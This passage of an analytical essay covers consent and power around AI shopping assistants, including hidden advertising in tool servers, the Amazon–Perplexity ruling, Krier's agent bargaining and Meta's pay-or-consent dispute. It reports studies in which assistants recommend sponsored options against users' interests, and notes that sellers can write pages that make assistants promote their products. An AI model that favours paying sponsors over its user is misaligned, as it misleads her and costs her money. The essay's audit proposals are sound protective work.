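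Somebody other than the provider may insert the advertising. Assistants often get information through outside tools, such as a hotel search program, and many of these tools use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. Of the 6,499 advertisements they checked, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Even a proper label reaches only the model, which may not pass it on to the user.

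Existing disclosure rules depend on a person seeing the advertisement. In the United States, the FTC requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure. In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and show on whose behalf it appears and why the user is seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching this information to each item that a tool returns, so that the app can display it regardless of what the model writes. This would prevent labels from being lost, but Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that labels alone do little against a persuasive assistant. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a stricter measure, a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

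A hidden commission can prevent the assistant's provider from relying on the user's consent while the firm she hired still can. Suppose the tenant's assistant favoured the £340 van because the provider earned a commission on it, and the van firm thought the payment was an ordinary booking fee that customers knew about. Like Enoch's bodyguard, the firm did the job at the agreed price and may keep the money. The provider can't rely on her approval, because she relied on its advice and it owed her the comparison with the £300 van. She should be able to recover the £40 difference from the provider. If the firm had paid to have its rivals' quotes ignored, it would have colluded with the provider, and she would have a complaint against both.

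### Amazon and Perplexity

Whether an assistant can widen someone's options depends partly on which shops let it use their sites. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and the dispute became public in November 2025. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's site, as PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports.

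The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. The court ruled that the user is the one who accesses a site through an agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

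The ruling concerned a temporary ban and did not decide the whole lawsuit. A customer can let Perplexity use her account, but she can't waive Amazon's rights, and the ruling doesn't imply that she can. The court avoided that problem by treating the visit to Amazon as hers, so if she may enter, she may use a tool to do it.

This seems right for an assistant that does what a customer could do herself, only faster. It is less obvious for one that places a heavy load on a shop's computers or makes mistakes that the shop has to fix, and Amazon may yet persuade a court on other grounds. The case concerns only whether the assistant may access the shop's site. An assistant with permission could still choose badly for the customer or serve the interests of the company that built it instead.

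### An assistant on the user's side

Amazon chooses the order in which its site shows products, so an outside assistant that ignored that order would weaken one of the most powerful option-setters. An assistant could also weaken the tenant's landlord. He could charge her nearly £1,250 a month for a flat worth £1,150 because her moving costs were £1,800. If £600 of that was the value of her time spent searching, reading leases and booking vans, and an assistant saved her all of it, he could charge only about £1,217.

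Assistants can also find options that nobody advertises. Bansal and colleagues note that businesses don't list every version of what they sell, and that people rarely call around to ask. An assistant could write to a hundred landlords asking whether any would accept a one-year lease at £1,050. It could refuse tracking on every cookie banner, which most people don't do because it takes a few seconds' effort. It could also warn a tenant about a clause that lets the landlord change the terms.

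There is some evidence that delegating to an AI assistant can work. When Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest business with the right items but didn't know about its amenities. The models were weak at finding and comparing businesses, but that weakness isn't inherent to delegation.

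Sellers will respond, however, by writing for the assistants. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to them, without inventing features. The product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, and the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites work showing that sellers can write pages that make real search assistants promote their products and discredit competitors' products. If every seller does this, assistants recommend all the products less often.

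A popular assistant would also set options for its users. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time and the other two models about 25% of the time, while no model ever picked certain brands of stapler. If millions of people used the same assistant, its choices could decide which firms survive. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes the wider danger as "autocomplete for life". People may find modern choices too complicated to handle without help, but if they accept it, they may end up living by priorities that aren't theirs. He wants assistants to ask questions that help users work out what they think, instead of steering them to an answer.

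This is good advice for choosing a career or a place to live. When hiring a removal van, most people would rather answer one question ("do you need movers?") than have a Socratic dialogue. But the tenant's assistant should have asked that question, because the answer changed which vans it looked for.

### What loyalty requires, and how to check it

A loyal assistant would choose what its user would choose if she had the time and knowledge to search for herself. She can test some of this without technical skill.

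| A loyal assistant | A check she can make | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks options by her criteria, whoever pays | Ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation | The table may omit options that it has already discarded |
| Tells her which rules removed options | Ask for the best option that each rule excluded | Its account may not match what it did |
| Doesn't use her circumstances against her | Repeat the request in a new session without mentioning her job or income | Answers also vary by chance |
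| Reveals who pays its provider | Look for payment labels that the app adds | Somebody has to declare the payments |
| Asks before costly or irreversible steps | Set a low spending limit and see when it asks | She may stop reading the requests |

Asking for a comparison table can sharply reduce sponsored recommendations. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. Using the operator instructions to tell GPT-4o to put the customer first reduced its rate only from 45% to 26%.

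Part of the effect must come from the instruction to pick the cheapest flight, which leaves little room for favouritism. Another prompt in the experiment, which gave a similar rule without the table, cut the rate to 2.4% on the open-weight models. A user who cares about comfort as well as price can't use such a simple rule. The experiment also gave the model the flights, so it doesn't show that a table would have uncovered the tenant's £300 van. To find the van, she would have to ask for the late quotes, which she doesn't know exist.

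Repeating the request can reveal some of what is missing. According to *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), a model's shortlist may change in content and order each time someone asks. If a cheaper van appears on the second attempt, the first search wasn't thorough. If the same van comes first every time, that shows only that the assistant is consistent, since an assistant influenced by a commission would also keep putting the same van first.

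Outside auditors can do much better, because they can send the same request thousands of times while varying the order, the sponsor and the customer's apparent wealth. Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing the results for each model and release, so that people can compare biases before choosing an assistant. The auditors would have to test the finished product, including the provider's private instructions and commissions, because a model that is impartial in a laboratory may become biased when a travel site instructs it to favour certain airlines.

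## Assessing rules and proposals that rest legitimacy on consent

Before the tenant could ask an AI assistant to book her van, she had to accept its provider's terms of service, which she probably didn't read. If she later objects to how the provider uses her data, it will point out that she agreed. Many laws and proposals treat such agreement as enough to make a company's continuing power legitimate, and philosophers had much the same argument about whether consent justified the power of kings.

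### Hume's ship

John Locke thought that people could consent to a government tacitly, merely by living in its territory or travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) with the example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. He will drown if he leaves, so his staying does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume thought that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is no freer to leave his country.

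Hume also argued that staying can imply consent only if a person thinks his allegiance is up to him. Most people, he said, believe they owe allegiance to their government by birth, so it would be absurd to say they chose it. He accepted that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but thought it had hardly ever existed, so governments needed some other foundation as well.

Hume's ship is a fair comparison for someone who would lose her customers or her contact with relatives if she left an app. But unlike the man carried aboard asleep, she joined knowing that she could refuse, and leaving won't kill her. She is more like the foreigner in Hume's essay who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws. Hume called the foreigner's choice the "truest tacit consent".

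Even that comparison works only if she knew the terms beforehand and they have stayed roughly the same. Leaving may also have been easy when she joined but become hard once all her friends were there. Hume thought that people could not live securely without government, but they can live without any particular social network, so its owner can't easily claim, as a government might, that necessity justifies its power.

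The sleeping passenger is a better match for people who never accepted any terms. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how the company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them. It used the photographs to build a facial recognition tool, which police forces then adopted.

### The case for consent as enough

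None of this troubles someone who thinks genuine consent is sufficient. Robert Nozick is the best-known philosopher who holds this view. In an example from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick saw no ground for complaint about this result if the fans were entitled to their money and gave it willingly. To prevent it, a government would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they chose.

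This view respects people's own judgment about their lives. It also doesn't require them to share any values, since a landlord and a tenant can agree on a rent while disagreeing about religion, politics and what a good life is. The strongest argument for it is that anyone who overrides people's consent is also setting their options. A council that bans two-year leases because it thinks tenants sign them too readily has more power than any landlord. Its officials may know less than the tenants do, and landlords may lobby them.

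Nozick's argument depends heavily on its first condition, that the fans were entitled to their money, because consent can transfer a rightful holding but can't make the original holding rightful. A recent proposal to let AI systems do much of the consenting faces the same difficulty.

### Agents that bargain for people

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) in a personal capacity. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't know what people on the spot know. It adds the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could make a deal that suited them all, without a regulator. In reality, people can't afford to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Krier thinks AI agents could do this for almost nothing.

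In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks that enter the street, and a delivery company's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. Krier prefers this to a ban because it distinguishes trivial harms from serious ones and essential trips from frivolous ones.

The result depends on who starts with the right. In an invented example, the longer route would cost the company £6. A comfortable family would want at least £20 to put up with the fumes and could pay £10 to avoid them. A poor family whose child is just as ill would accept £4, because it needs the money today, and could pay only £1.

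| Who starts with the right | Comfortable family | Poor family |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, to clean air | The truck goes round | The truck comes through and pays £4 to £6 |
| Drivers, to use the street | The family pays £6 to £10 and the truck goes round | The truck comes through and pays nothing |

Everyone in the table agrees to what happens, yet the poor family's child breathes the fumes in both cases. Krier recognizes this problem, describing a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. He calls the starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them.

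This is a sensible answer, but it means elections and courts have to justify the starting rights. As with the town budgets, the agents bargain from a fallback that somebody else has set, and their agreement can't make that fallback fair.

Krier also suggests giving poor people vouchers for good agents, and deciding some community questions through a separate process in which everyone's vote counts equally. Vouchers would partly answer a reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog who worried that the rich would have better agents. A good agent might get the poor family £6 instead of £4, but it couldn't make the family rich enough to refuse.

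Krier also considers how the right to refuse can be abused. If a developer who wants to put up an ugly building must find a price that every homeowner will accept, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that homeowners could join a voluntary club that makes the developer a single offer. He would also make people who keep naming very high prices lose voting weight or pay a fee based on the price they name. Residents who block a project would have to compensate the people who lose out as a result, such as those paying higher rents.

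Suppose a woman sincerely wouldn't give up her view for less than £500,000. If the annual fee were 1% of that price, she would pay £5,000 a year to keep refusing. Krier has a good reason for such rules, since homeowners who block new flats keep the tenant's rent high. But the rules make homeowners pay for a right to refuse, and somebody would have to impose them on people who never agreed to them.

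Krier doesn't claim that bargaining can settle everything. He wants the state to enforce contracts and forbid some actions outright, such as those that could cause a man-made pandemic. But within the law, he would let the companies that provide agents set their own rules, because a dissatisfied user is "not a captive" and can go to a competitor. He expects the cost of switching to approach zero.

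If he is right about that, users will be able to leave a company easily enough to limit its power. But an agent that has spent years learning what someone wants will be hard to replace unless she can take that knowledge with her. Krier says she should have complete control over it, but a provider would have little reason to allow that unless competition or the law forced it to. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, also concludes that much depends on whether the agents work within one platform or across several.

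Others share Krier's hopes. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives". The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which agents help people at a gathering propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. The experiment could show whether bargaining through agents works among people who have chosen to take part. The harder cases involve people like the poor family, who can't easily move away from the street.

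### Pay or consent

Europe has already had a long dispute over a simpler bargain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent must be free, informed and specific to a purpose, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to get a user's consent before combining her personal data from different services for advertising, and to offer her a less personalised but equivalent alternative if she refuses.

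Meta's offer to users of Facebook and Instagram has changed several times since 2023.

| Start of the offer | Monthly price of a subscription without ads | Free choices |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | €9.99 on the web, €12.99 on a phone | Fully personalised ads |
| November 2024 | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 on a phone | Fully personalised ads, or less personalised ads on a later screen |
| January 2026 | Still available | The same two, but everyone who picks ads must choose between them |

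Under the first offer, an Instagram user on a phone had to pay about €156 a year to avoid the tracking. The less personalised ads use much less information. Fortune (2024) reported that they draw on what a user has seen in her current session, up to two hours back, as well as how she responds to ads and facts such as her age, gender and location.

In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in an opinion that large platforms would usually be unable to obtain valid consent if people's only choices were to pay or to accept tracking for advertising. It urged the platforms to consider adding another free option that used less data. *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert*, a critical commentary, argues that the board struggled to restrict big technology companies without harming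 newspapers that had long used the same model.

On 23 April 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, fined Meta €200 million, about half a day of the company's worldwide revenue (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The Commission objected that Meta's original offer gave users no specific choice of an equivalent service that used less of their data. The decision covered the period from March 2024, when the law began to apply to Meta, until the company changed the offer that November.

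In December 2025 the European Commission welcomed the new version and promised to gather evidence on how many people chose each option (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). Meta (2026) said in its March compliance report that users would no longer be able to dismiss the choice and that it had appealed against the fine. The Commission had not declared the new version lawful.

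### Meta's defence

Tim Lamb, a vice-president in Meta's legal department, makes the company's case in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025). He points to a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court accepted that a dominant company could obtain valid consent while offering a paid alternative, and notes that many other European companies still use this model. He argues that Meta deserves payment for a service people choose to use, and that nobody expects broadband or newspapers to be free just because they are essential.

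Lamb also says that the less personalised ads serve people badly. Users closed ads for reasons such as "irrelevant" or "repetitive" almost 800% more often, or nearly nine times as often, and the ads led to 70% fewer purchases and other responses on Meta's own services. He doesn't give the original rate at which users closed ads. If they had closed one ad in 10,000, they would now close about nine. The fall in responses matters to small businesses that rely on these ads, but it is irrelevant to whether anyone freely agreed to the tracking.

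The court's judgment is less helpful to Meta than Lamb suggests. It required an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee", which leaves open when a fee is necessary and how much is appropriate. The Digital Markets Act is also a separate law with its own requirements. His argument about payment is stronger, because a company that is not allowed to track its users or charge them still needs a source of revenue.

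### Applying the earlier questions to the offer

A user who accepts personalised ads permits continuing surveillance, so she needs to know what it involves. According to *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, Meta's screens describe the benefits of personalised ads but don't mention the company's intensive tracking. The screens also call the service "free of charge". A German court has asked the EU's highest court whether calling a service free misleads people when the company makes money from their data.

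The original offer looks different depending on the baseline. Compared with having no Facebook account, both options were improvements, and Meta had no duty to run a social network for anyone. But once the Digital Markets Act applied, users were entitled to an equivalent service with less use of their data. Meta then resembled the public pharmacist who demanded $50 for medicine her customer should have received for free. EDRi's *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) similarly complains, on behalf of digital rights groups, that the model made people pay for a right.

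Enoch's account leads to the same conclusion. The user agreed to tracking in preference to paying €9.99 a month, but not in preference to a free service with less tracking. Meta owed her that free option, so it can't rely on her agreement from that period. A user offered the same two options in a country whose law didn't require the third couldn't make the same legal complaint. Her moral complaint would depend on whether people are entitled to such an alternative even where the law doesn't require it.

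Meta didn't force anyone to join, but it benefits because people can't move to a rival network without their friends. This makes the charge of unfair advantage more plausible than it would be against a small newspaper, whose readers can easily go elsewhere. It also gives regulators a principled reason to treat Meta differently from the publishers Lamb mentions.

The design has improved but still doesn't present the options equally. In the 2024 version, Meta told people they were "all set" before they reached the choice between the two kinds of ads, and BEUC thinks most never reached it. Meta has removed that screen. But the less personalised option still comes on a later screen than the subscription, in less attractive terms, and users' previous setting is likely to be already selected. Since that setting was usually full personalisation, many people have to reverse a choice they never knowingly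 made. Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) asks for all three options on the first screen, with none preselected.

The less personalised version also has breaks in which users must wait for an ad. BEUC says that having less data doesn't require Meta to interrupt people. That is true, but Meta could reply that it may need the breaks to make up for lost income. If that is all they do, they are a fairer way to fund the service than surveillance. If they are longer than needed to recover that income, they serve to push people back into tracking. Meta has the figures that would show which is the case. Even breaks that only recover lost income might be unlawful, because the law requires the alternative to be equivalent, whether or not it is equally profitable.

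Years of free, tracked services may also have taught users to see tracking as normal, but one can object to the offer without proving this. The history of the dispute reveals more about who controls the terms. Meta repeatedly improved its offer after pressure from regulators, who could overrule the company and so gave users some protection. Users' own refusals would have protected them very little, because refusing one by one never produced the missing option.

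### Europe's proposed changes

In November 2025 the Commission proposed new rules on consent as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The rules as originally proposed would require websites to let people refuse tracking with one click and to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Browsers could eventually send a person's choice to every site automatically, and most sites would have to respect it.

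The browser setting is the best part of the plan, since the cookie banner experiments suggested that people would gain more from choosing once than from any improvement to the banners. But browser makers would then set the options, with control over the wording and the default. The proposal also exempts media companies from obeying the signal, to protect their advertising income, so readers of news sites might still see banners.

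The package would also confirm that companies can often use personal data to develop AI systems without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. People could object, but only if they knew that a company had their data. Pistilli and Trevelin had already warned that the turn towards simpler rules might weaken privacy, but their argument implies that asking everyone for consent wouldn't solve the problem.

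### Why informed consent to AI training may fail

One difficulty is the scope of consent. An actor may allow a company to use her recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could also make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that nobody can foresee everything such a model might produce, so even careful disclosure can't make her consent fully informed.

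This argument is convincing about permission for unlimited use, but less so about limited permission. If the company may use the actor's voice only to read audiobooks, she doesn't have to foresee every sentence. She can agree to some discretion within known limits, as a diner does when letting the chef choose the meal. The problem is then to keep everyone who later obtains the model within those limits.

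The second difficulty is withdrawal. Once a model has been trained on the actor's recordings, deleting the files doesn't remove their influence from it. One technique divides the training data into parts so that engineers can redo only the training on the part that included her recordings. With 20 equal parts, that would take about a twentieth of the work of starting again. Retraining wouldn't recall audio the model had already produced, or correct other models trained on that audio. A company that can't undo the use of her data should therefore not tell her that she can withdraw at any time.

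Pistilli and Trevelin call the remaining difficulty the "autonomy trap". Someone who shares her financial history may help to train a lending system that later refuses her a loan, so her own autonomous choice reduces her options. But many valid choices, such as signing a two-year lease, also limit later ones. The trap is more worrying if she couldn't have known about the effect, or if the system changes what she will agree to next. Anthropic addresses a comparable case in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. It doesn't treat a model's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shaped the endorsement.

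One person's refusal may also fail to protect her. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how the American retailer Target inferred from shopping patterns that some of its customers were pregnant. If thousands of other women consent to let a shop connect their purchases with their due dates, the shop can make a good guess about whether a customer who never told it anything is pregnant.

### What could stand beside consent

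The simplest addition is a limit that applies whatever people have agreed to. BEUC cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that companies like Meta must limit the amount and type of personal data they use for advertising, and how long they use it. Such a limit seems workable, since by Lamb's own figures Meta's less personalised ads use almost 90% less data. The objection is that a limit overrides people who understand the tracking and prefer better-matched ads. It also gives officials the power that defenders of consent fear. Such limits are easiest to justify when the harm falls on other people or is hard to reverse, as it is with a cloned voice.

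The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog want companies that hold people's data to owe those people a duty of loyalty, somewhat as a lawyer does to a client. A loyal company couldn't use what it knows about someone against her interests, even if she had clicked "agree". Such a duty would suit an AI assistant that its user pays for. Lina Khan and David Pozen, who criticised an earlier version of the idea, doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its directors owed duties to shareholders who profit from advertising. A law could put users first, but a company that depends on targeted ads would then have to change its business, not just take on another duty.

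People can also bargain as a group. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. A union can refuse an offer that no single actor could afford to turn down, and it has lawyers to read the terms. Pistilli and Trevelin say it remains unclear how far these agreements protect actors.

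Under collective control, a group can also impose terms on its own members. The actors' agreements reduce this danger by leaving the final choice to each actor, but individual choice isn't possible when the decision is whether a shop may infer pregnancies from everyone's purchases. Most people whose words and photographs were used to train AI models also have no union to bargain for them. Somebody would have to create one and decide who could speak for its members, including those who wanted no deal.
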